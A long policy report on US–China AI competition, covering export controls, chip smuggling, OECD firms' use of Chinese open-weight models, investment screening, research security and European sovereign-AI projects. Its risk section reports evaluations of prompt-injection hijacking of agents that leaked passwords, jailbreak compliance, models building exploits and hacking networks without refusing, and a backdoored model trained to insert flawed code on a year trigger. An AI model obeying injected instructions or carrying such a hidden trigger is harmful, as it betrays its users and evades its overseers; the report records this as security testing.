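Chinese developers have often said that chips hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. A month later Lin Junyang, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while American rivals could spend heavily on research. Tencent cut its planned capital spending for 2025 partly because it could not get enough AI chips.

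Developers have some reason to exaggerate chip shortages, because they can use them to excuse a disappointing model or to argue for state help. But a listed company like Tencent gains little from telling shareholders that it can't spend its budget. Model delays are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips fits well with a shortage, but the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is ambiguous because safeguards against distillation contributed to it.

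Prices also suggest that the controls restrict supply. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese traders were selling servers with eight B200 chips for about 50% more than the American price. If Chinese companies could easily get all the chips they wanted, competition between traders would remove most of that premium. But a well-funded developer willing to break the law could afford the best chips even at that price, so the limit was probably how many chips the traders could obtain.

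Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia computing capacity abroad before the US government could tighten the rules. The companies evidently thought Chinese chips would be a poor replacement.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling cases have become much larger. In October 2025 a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some of which went to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes false shipping papers and more than $50 million in payments from China. In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

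The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought them in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself, and a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went there within a few weeks in spring 2025. When inspectors came, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of dummy servers and had used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto them.

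Prosecutors had charged three people in the case by March 2026, and in December they charged a fourth, Shuwei Shao. They say Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Shao owns a company that makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*. No court has ruled on these allegations. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after its inspectors sensed that the company did not want them to look at some boxes. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to senators that smugglers were getting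 computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The largest known smuggling case that prosecutors have found involved $2.5 billion of servers. At about $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that buys roughly 60,000 chips, equivalent to 60,000 H100s if they were all of that generation or 150,000 if they were all B200s. ChinaTalk estimated that China had smuggled chips equivalent to 452,000 H100s. Even if every server in the case reached China, they would account for between an eighth and a third of that total. Either much of the trade is still undetected or the estimate is too high.

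Location tracking would make the dummy-server trick much harder. A genuine chip can answer a coded message from a server at a known place, and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow answer doesn't prove that a chip has been moved, because networks are often slow, but a chip that never answers would give inspectors a reason to visit. Nvidia has tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, and said in late November that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Smugglers could still disconnect chips from the internet, which would be inconvenient but possible in a private data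 centre.

China gets more compute from renting chips than from smuggling them. On ChinaTalk's figures, ending rentals would cut China's share of world compute from about 14% to 9%, and ending smuggling too would cut it to about 7%. Neither route will close completely, but Congress could probably reduce China's compute more by restricting rentals than by refusing to allow H200 sales, which Beijing is already blocking.

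One argument for letting Chinese developers rent computing power abroad is that the owner of a data centre in an OECD state or a friendly country can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut that customer off. Chips inside China allow neither. Rental also brings income to the countries that host the data centres. Rental with checks on the customer is better than smuggling for keeping watch over Chinese developers, but it works against the aim of slowing them down.

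### Have the controls helped Huawei?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others have argued that controls backfire because they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. They are partly right. Before the controls, a Chinese company had little reason to put up with Huawei's software when it could buy from Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy domestic tools when they could buy foreign ones. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new production capacity.

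But China wanted to replace foreign chips long before 2022. The state created its main chip fund in 2014, and Made in China 2025, published the next year, set ambitious targets for self-sufficiency. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to do what their government already wanted.

Selling Nvidia chips to China would also do little to hold Huawei back now, because Huawei can already sell all the AI chips it makes. Its output depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get. If China bought 500,000 H200s, Huawei would most likely make as many chips as before, and China would have the H200s as well. The argument for sales would be stronger if Huawei had plenty of memory and too few customers.

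Controls on chipmaking machines have a different weakness. Chinese chipmakers saw them coming and stocked up during the years of public negotiation before they came into force. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's system sales in the first half of 2024, and SMIC can use the DUV machines China bought to make Huawei's chips. The machines still need servicing, so the MATCH Act's licence requirement for that work could affect equipment that has been in China for years.

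Jin and colleagues looked for another side effect, a shift towards open models and software that no foreign government can withdraw. They counted "forks", copies that developers make of a software project to change it, around major American policy events. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for language model projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The rise was clearest around events that restricted access to computing power. This is consistent with controls pushing Chinese developers towards open systems, but forks are a crude measure of interest. The first controls also came less than two months before the release of ChatGPT, which changed what developers everywhere were working on.

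### What would China have without controls?

China's four-to-eight-month lag doesn't show whether the export controls work, because we can't observe how China would have done without them. Chinese models might be good because the controls failed, or they might have been even better without the controls.

By a rough calculation, **one year of unrestricted Nvidia sales could have doubled China's computing power.** In 2025 Huang put the Chinese market for Nvidia's AI chips at about $50 billion a year. At $40,000 for a B200 and its share of a server, that would buy 1.25 million chips, or about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Huang had a motive to overestimate because he wanted to sell the chips, but even half that amount would be a big change.

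Doubling compute would be equivalent to a little over three months of progress, rather than halving the lag, on Epoch AI's older estimates. In those estimates, the compute used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two thirds a year. Together they increased effective compute about 13-fold a year, which makes one doubling equivalent to 12 × ln 2 / ln 13, or about 3.2 months.

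So the controls may account for a few months of the American lead, a large part of the total of four to eight months. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Without controls, Chinese companies might have used the extra chips to serve customers and might have worked less hard on efficiency. Several years of unrestricted purchases would have mattered more than one. The estimate also holds Beijing's policy fixed, although Chinese officials might not have blocked Nvidia chips if Washington had never blocked them.

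The effect of export controls should grow if AI takes over more AI research. It will also depend on the controls on chipmaking tools, which affect what chips China can make in the 2030s. An 18-month ban on a chip that Nvidia will soon replace has a small effect by comparison.

### China's countermeasures

China has found chokepoints of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, and makes most of those magnets. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it required export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks Ford and Suzuki had to stop some production.

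In October 2025 China went much further and copied the American approach. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would have reviewed applications related to advanced chips case by case. The measures came days after the United States had extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. At the end of the month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both rules for a year, which showed that China could get an American export control suspended.

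The ownership rule contributed to a dispute between the Netherlands and China that disrupted car production. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the billion, and its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. On 30 September 2025, the day after the American announcement, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the loss of technology and production to China. China then banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packages about 70% of its chips. Honda cut production in North America, and German carmakers warned of stoppages. By the time the Dutch suspended their order in November, Washington had shelved the rule that had made the matter urgent, but Nexperia's European and Chinese operations were still in dispute.

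In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

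China's export controls on AI give it far less leverage than its controls on rare earths, because customers who lose access to a Chinese model can buy a better American one. The AI controls may be more useful for keeping Chinese companies and their methods at home, as with the review of Meta's purchase of Manus. They could also hamper Chinese developers who rent chips abroad, if Chinese officials count running a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre as an export.

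Beijing has objected to the new American measures since July, when it called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If Congress passes them, China would probably respond.

### Who pays, and will allies stay aligned?

China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024. ASML expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, though part of the fall reflects the end of the stockpiling rush. Tokyo Electron made more than 40% of its sales in China in the year to March 2024. Both companies spend a lot on research, and lost sales leave them less money for it. Chinese competitors also want their customers.

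South Korean firms are exposed in another way, through their plants in China. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their ordinary memory chips there, and the plants need American machines. At the end of 2025, Washington replaced the companies' open-ended permission to import these machines with yearly approvals. The ban on selling HBM to China costs them less for now, because buyers elsewhere want more of it than they can make.

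An ally that restricts sales on its own may lose them to a foreign competitor. If the Netherlands blocked exports of an older DUV machine and Japan did not, Nikon could sell one instead. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for coordinating such controls, can't solve this because it works by consensus and Russia, as a member, can block decisions, so the main supplier countries have to negotiate among themselves.

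American inconsistency makes those negotiations harder. The US government approved H200 sales, which benefit an American company, while Congress prepared to press the Dutch and Japanese to sell less. It also traded away the ownership rule after the Dutch had already been caught up in its effects. The Dutch could reasonably doubt that the next restriction would last. The MATCH Act would partly address that doubt by putting the controls into law, but it also threatens allies. If they do not align within 150 days, the United States could use its rules on foreign-made goods to block the sales anyway.

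The threat of American bans is credible against ASML, which can't easily replace its American parts, but it may work less well over a decade. Toolmakers that expect sudden bans have a reason to design American technology out of their machines, which would weaken the rule that lets Washington restrict sales of foreign-made tools.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a friendlier attempt at coordination, in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore signed its founding declaration with the United States. The declaration covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It commits members to work together on secure supplies, but it is not binding and sets no common export controls. The Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV machines, attended the first meeting but did not sign at the time.

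Export controls last only as long as the allies can withstand Chinese retaliation. In 2025, that retaliation left carmakers short of magnets within weeks, and the United States backed down. Pax Silica could still help, because shared stockpiles and new refineries would give governments more time before they had to give in. Stockpiles could be ready within a year or two, but refineries take longer, and the Dutch and Japanese will have to respond to the MATCH Act's demands well before any open.

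## Should OECD states restrict Chinese models, investment and research ties?

OECD states have good reason to keep Chinese AI models out of government systems and critical infrastructure, but a general ban would be costly and hard to enforce. Screening investment is cheap and stops some technology transfers. Broad limits on Chinese researchers are the riskiest option because many of the best AI researchers in the United States came from China.

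### Why do Chinese developers give their models away?

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, as saying that an open model brings attention that helps sell paid services. Li also thought Z.ai had to publish its weights to reach Americans, because they would not send their requests to a Chinese company's servers.

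The chip shortage is another reason to publish models, since customers who download a model run it on their own chips. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a published model, and that Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run it offline on classified data.

Some Chinese developers keep models closed. ByteDance does this with its Doubao models, and Alibaba did it with Qwen 3 Max so that it could sell access. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes it as uncertain whether giving models away will be profitable in the long run. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

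### How widely do OECD economies use Chinese models?

By March 2026, developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times, about twice as often as Meta's Llama models, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Downloads are a poor count of users because automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly. Research papers give a better idea of actual use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Of those, 60.5% used a Chinese family, which is about 27% of all the single-family papers. Many of the authors work in China, but Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers used Chinese open models at similar rates.

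Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. The 30% figure closely matches a study of OpenRouter traffic, in which Chinese open models reached nearly 30% in some weeks but averaged about 13% over the year. OpenRouter's figures overstate China's share of the whole market, so the true global share was probably much lower.

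The best evidence on large companies comes from the two House committee chairs' investigation, which IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes:

- **Airbnb** runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash**, the delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
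- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, the flagship model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only because an outside developer recognised the model.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures don't capture this kind of use. Jin and colleagues found a similar gap in American patents, which almost never mention Chinese models even though researchers at American companies use them. Company lawyers may prefer to leave the models out.

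The companies use Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough, and because a company can retrain them on its own data. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concede that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.

### Which risks remain when a firm runs the model itself?

| Risk | Using the developer's app or servers | Running the weights on its own machines |
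|---|---|---|
| Data reaches China | Yes | No, unless other software sends it |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes | Yes, though retraining may reduce them |
| Outsiders hijack an AI agent | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals misuse the model | Developer can block some requests | Nobody can block them |
| Hidden behaviour | Developer can change the model at any time | Possible, but the model stays fixed for testing |
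| Loss of access | Could happen overnight | Affects only newer versions |

The risk to users' data is the easiest to remove. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleges that the DeepSeek app sends users' data to China, where the National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist the security services. Airbnb avoids this risk by running Chinese models on servers in the United States.

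Chinese models' censorship is built into their weights. CAISI found that 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones agreed with misleading Communist Party claims, compared with 2–3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. On a later, larger set of questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, CAISI reported. Retraining doesn't necessarily remove the slant. A Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's own government, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Such a slant matters far more to a school or a public broadcaster than to a firm that summarises complaints about holiday flats.

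In September 2025 CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had hidden in an email or document. Some of the hijacked agents sent out their users' passwords in the simulation. The same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models.

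Newer Chinese models have done better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, although it gave way sooner than American models to attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it. Rejecting every Chinese model because of the 2025 results would mean relying on old evidence.

GLM-5.2 was much weaker at refusing to help attackers. It refused most openly malicious questions, but none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute found its successor, GLM-5.3, more than twice as good at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work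 for Anthropic, a competitor, but other testers have also raised concerns. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

In December Britain's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 at hacking a new set of simulated company networks. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Chinese models were far behind in cyber tests as recently as the summer, so the American lead may be shorter in this field than in general ability.

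OECD governments can't solve the misuse problem by telling their own companies not to use Chinese models, because criminals can still download the models. The House committee chairs cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Open American models would create the same problem if they were as capable. Fixing software flaws faster would help protect against attacks using either country's models.

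Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to assess. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has done this on purpose. The nearest thing to evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but 27% when the prompt mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of political training. It is still worrying, because a tester who didn't mention Tibet would have missed it.

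### Will companies become dependent?

The committee chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models are harder to trace than telecoms equipment because a company can modify a model, rename it and sell it inside another product.

But they are usually much easier to replace. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though it estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months. Beijing also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

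China could stop publishing new models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, its commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026, and the options went as far as barring public release. Foreign firms' existing models would then quickly become outdated. That would be expensive for companies with no alternative, but the harm would take months to appear, whereas being cut off from the developer's servers would disrupt them immediately.

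### What have governments restricted so far?

Most early bans targeted DeepSeek's app or its use on official devices. Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. Australia banned its products from government systems the next month. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores. The US defence law for 2026 required the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

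In July 2025 the Czech Republic banned DeepSeek's products from public administration, but the cyber agency's warning behind the ban exempted open models that run locally without contacting the company's servers. This is the most useful distinction because it addresses data leaks without prohibiting research, though it doesn't address slanted answers or hidden behaviour.

The House committee chairs want to go further. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list that shows buyers which models a product contains.

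### Four ways to respond

A **general ban** would stop law-abiding firms from using Chinese models, but not attackers. Cheung and Wang write that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published model weights. It could perhaps stretch its powers over the sale and use of foreign technology, which it used to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. Enforcement would still be difficult, as Cursor's unlabelled use of a Moonshot model shows. Companies would pay more for AI, and researchers would lose some of their most common tools.

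**A ban limited to government and sensitive infrastructure** covers the systems where a hidden flaw would do the most damage. A power company or defence ministry can afford a more expensive model, and governments can enforce the ban through contracts. The ban would work badly without something like the bill of materials, because suppliers may not know what is in the software they resell.

**Testing and certification** would leave most firms free to choose and would also catch dangerous American models. According to NIST, CAISI already has an agreement to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy. But CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, by which time anyone could have downloaded it. CNAS (2026) has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours. That could give warning of new cyber capabilities, but three days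 is very little time to look for a hidden trigger, and no test can rule one out. Certificates should therefore list what testers looked for rather than declare a model safe.

**Funding open models** is the only one of the four options that would give private firms a reason to stop using Chinese models voluntarily. It is expensive, because a model that falls behind will lose its users within months. Governments that publish more capable weights to reduce dependence on China will also make them available to attackers.

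A targeted ban combined with quick public testing looks best for now. OECD governments could start both soon without having to prove that Chinese models contain back doors.

### Does screening investment help?

Inbound screening lets a government review a foreign investment and block it or set conditions. Germany let the Chinese appliance maker Midea buy Kuka, its best-known maker of industrial robots, in 2016, and tightened its rules the next year. A 2018 American law extended screening to some minority stakes in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive data. Since 2022 Britain has required investors to report certain deals in 17 sectors, including AI. British screening can also apply to universities. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to require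 every member state to screen investments in fields such as AI and chips.

Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to $5 billion in 2018, according to Rhodium Group. US investment screening contributed, but Beijing was also restricting money leaving China. American AI companies seem to lose little from reduced Chinese investment, because they have plenty of other investors. European start-ups have fewer and may be hurt more. Screening does not restrict distillation, published research or hiring.

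Outbound screening covers investment from OECD states into China. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese AI developers, based partly on the compute used to train their models. Americans must report investments in companies developing models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and may not invest if the training takes more than 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so on compute alone, an investment in its development would be reportable but not banned. Investments in developing models for military or mass surveillance use are banned regardless of compute. A law passed in December 2025 makes the system permanent and extends it to high-performance computing and hypersonic weapons, with new rules due by March 2027. The European Commission has so far only asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in AI, chips and quantum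 technology.

American investors used to be important to Chinese AI. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they took part in about 17% of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. But DeepSeek and Moonshot raised billions of dollars in 2026, mostly from Chinese investors. The US rule restricting these investments probably has less effect on funding than on the help that comes with American money, such as introductions to customers and support with hiring. Americans can also generally still buy shares on a stock exchange, and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rule costs little beyond paperwork and missed profits, but its benefit also looks small.

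### What do research-security rules stop?

Universities and funding agencies have to worry about researchers with undisclosed ties to the Chinese state or armed forces. American agencies require grant applicants to disclose foreign funding and positions, and a 2022 law excludes members of certain foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. Since 2024 Canada has refused federal money for sensitive research, including advanced AI, if anyone on the project is affiliated with one of about 100 listed institutions, most of them Chinese. Britain makes many foreign researchers in sensitive fields obtain security clearance before they apply for a visa.

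These rules can stop a military university from joining a publicly funded project. It is harder to show that they have slowed Chinese AI, because most AI research is published openly online and companies do the most valuable work. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. Rules on university grants would not have prevented this theft, though tighter control of access to files inside Google might have.

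Heavy enforcement can also frighten scientists it isn't meant to target. The US Justice Department started its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, to combat economic espionage, but it also prosecuted several academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties, and a number of those cases collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 42% said they were afraid to do research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Many of them may never leave, but laboratories also suffer if scientists stay and stop applying for grants.

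### Where do AI researchers train and work?

MacroPolo picked out roughly the top fifth of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and counted them by where they took their first degree and where they worked.

| Share of top researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
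| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

In 2022, people with Chinese first degrees made up 38% of the top researchers at American institutions, slightly more than people with American first degrees. The figures are old, and because they are based on conference papers, they miss people at companies that keep their work secret. But they make it seem unlikely that American laboratories could quickly replace their Chinese staff.

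China also relies less on foreign universities than it used to. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time in the United States, often only a year. Refusing visas to Chinese students would therefore not have prevented DeepSeek.

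Since June 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it thinks support military-civil fusion. Georgetown researchers estimated that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 postgraduates a year in science and engineering. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but Donald Trump later said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The administration also put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the main skilled-work visa. The unpredictability alone might deter students from starting a five-year doctorate in the United States.

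Critics object that restrictions send talent back to China, and there is a precedent. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

There has been no such exodus in AI so far. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. This weakens the case for broad visa limits. To stop at most 13 researchers from taking their experience to China, the United States would have had to do without the other 87. Current students may be more likely to leave than people with established careers, so the ratio may be less favourable now, but it would have to fall a long way before excluding everyone made sense.

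Screening for particular risks is easier to defend. A visa officer can refuse someone sent by a military laboratory, and an AI company can limit access to its model weights regardless of nationality. Beijing evidently values scientific talent too, since it has told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States and in October 2025 introduced a new visa for young foreign scientists. Other OECD states could gain from American restrictions by offering the affected researchers secure jobs and residence, though many will also want more computing power than a European or Canadian university can provide.

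## Can OECD states outside the United States build AI capability of their own?

Most rich OECD states can afford data centres, their own applications, and models that are some way behind the best. No government outside the United States has a plan large enough to build a frontier model and stay at the frontier. Several OECD states together could pay for such a plan, but they would have to agree quickly on who controls the model, and they would still need American chips.

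### Dependence on two countries

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its strongest models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had long held in its published opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

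The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on security, but said it could bring the restrictions back. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

American officials were worried about a way around the models' safeguards, not about their allies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, considers this more alarming because it means allies can lose access to frontier AI as a side effect of a domestic American decision. A government that loses access this way has no obvious concession to offer.

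Chinese open-weight models are a partial solution, though they may give slanted answers or contain hidden flaws, and new releases may stop. They also undercut domestic developers. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by the American think tank Brookings, argues that near-frontier Chinese models cost so little that the commercial case for building another general-purpose model is weak.

### What can a country own?

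Governments use "sovereign AI" to describe anything from making chips to running a chatbot in the national language. A practical test is whether a country could keep a service running if a foreign supplier or government cut off access. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, points out that a model hosted at home may still depend on foreign chips, software tools and updates. Local hosting alone also offers little protection against legal restrictions. The June order applied to foreigners everywhere, so using Fable 5 through a data centre in Frankfurt would not have exempted them.

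| Layer | What the country controls | What it still imports | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Design or manufacture of AI processors | Machines, memory, design software | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Data centres | Who gets computing time, and under which laws | Processors | €4–5 billion for a very large site |
| Models | Training and weights | Processors | Hundreds of millions for a useful model, hundreds of billions for a frontier developer |
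| Applications | Local data, fine-tuning, daily operation | Often an American or Chinese base model | Within reach of a ministry or hospital group |

Chips are the hardest part of AI capability to build domestically. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026), a European Commission presentation, put the EU's dependence on foreign AI chips and systems at about 100%. Japan has gone furthest in trying to reduce its own dependence. It has promised about 2.9 trillion yen (roughly $19 billion) to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that wants to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. Rapidus will still need ASML's machines, and it has to win customers from TSMC.

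Imported chips are safer than rented models. Chips that a government already owns keep working if the United States stops selling new ones. With a downloaded open-weight model, they could serve hospitals and tax offices for years. The system would fall steadily behind the frontier, but almost any OECD state can afford it as a fallback.

### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's AI Continent plan of April 2025 aims to at least triple the bloc's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The EU already supports 19 "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers. The plan's largest projects are "gigafactories", sites big enough to train frontier models. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven of them, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).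 If all seven go ahead, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute.

The headline budget is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and the rest from private investors. Most of the public money is not yet certain. The EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on a long-term budget that member states haven't agreed. National governments must at least match the EU's share. Agence Europe reported that France has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from a French site.

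Governments promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running rather than pay for its construction, so taxpayers don't pay for sites that never open. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital policy group Open Future, reports that the EU's purchases are capped at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If national governments only match that, public buyers cover about a third of that cost and the operator has to find other customers. The tender allows those customers to be American cloud companies, and the services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Some gigafactories could therefore depend on the companies whose dominance they were supposed to reduce.

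Progress on Europe's AI gigafactories has been slow. Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says* reported that companies submitted 76 expressions of interest in 2025 and said they were ready to invest more than €230 billion. By 22 October 2026 the Commission had no formal bids, and it moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids may not mean much, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The next delay is more worrying. The official notice, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish committing their money.

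The EU had planned to choose the winning gigafactory bids in early 2027 and have sites running within 18 months, so the first would open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing about 2.5 times a year, it will be roughly six times as large in two years. At that rate, Europe's share of the total would shrink even if the gigafactories doubled its capacity.

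### South Korea's model competition

South Korea has concentrated on building models. In August 2025 its science ministry started a competition between five teams, which received chips, data and help with hiring. The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two remained. *South Korea funds LG Exaone 4.0, SKT A.X for AI sovereignty* (Gülen, 2025) put the programme's budget at 530 billion won, about $390 million.

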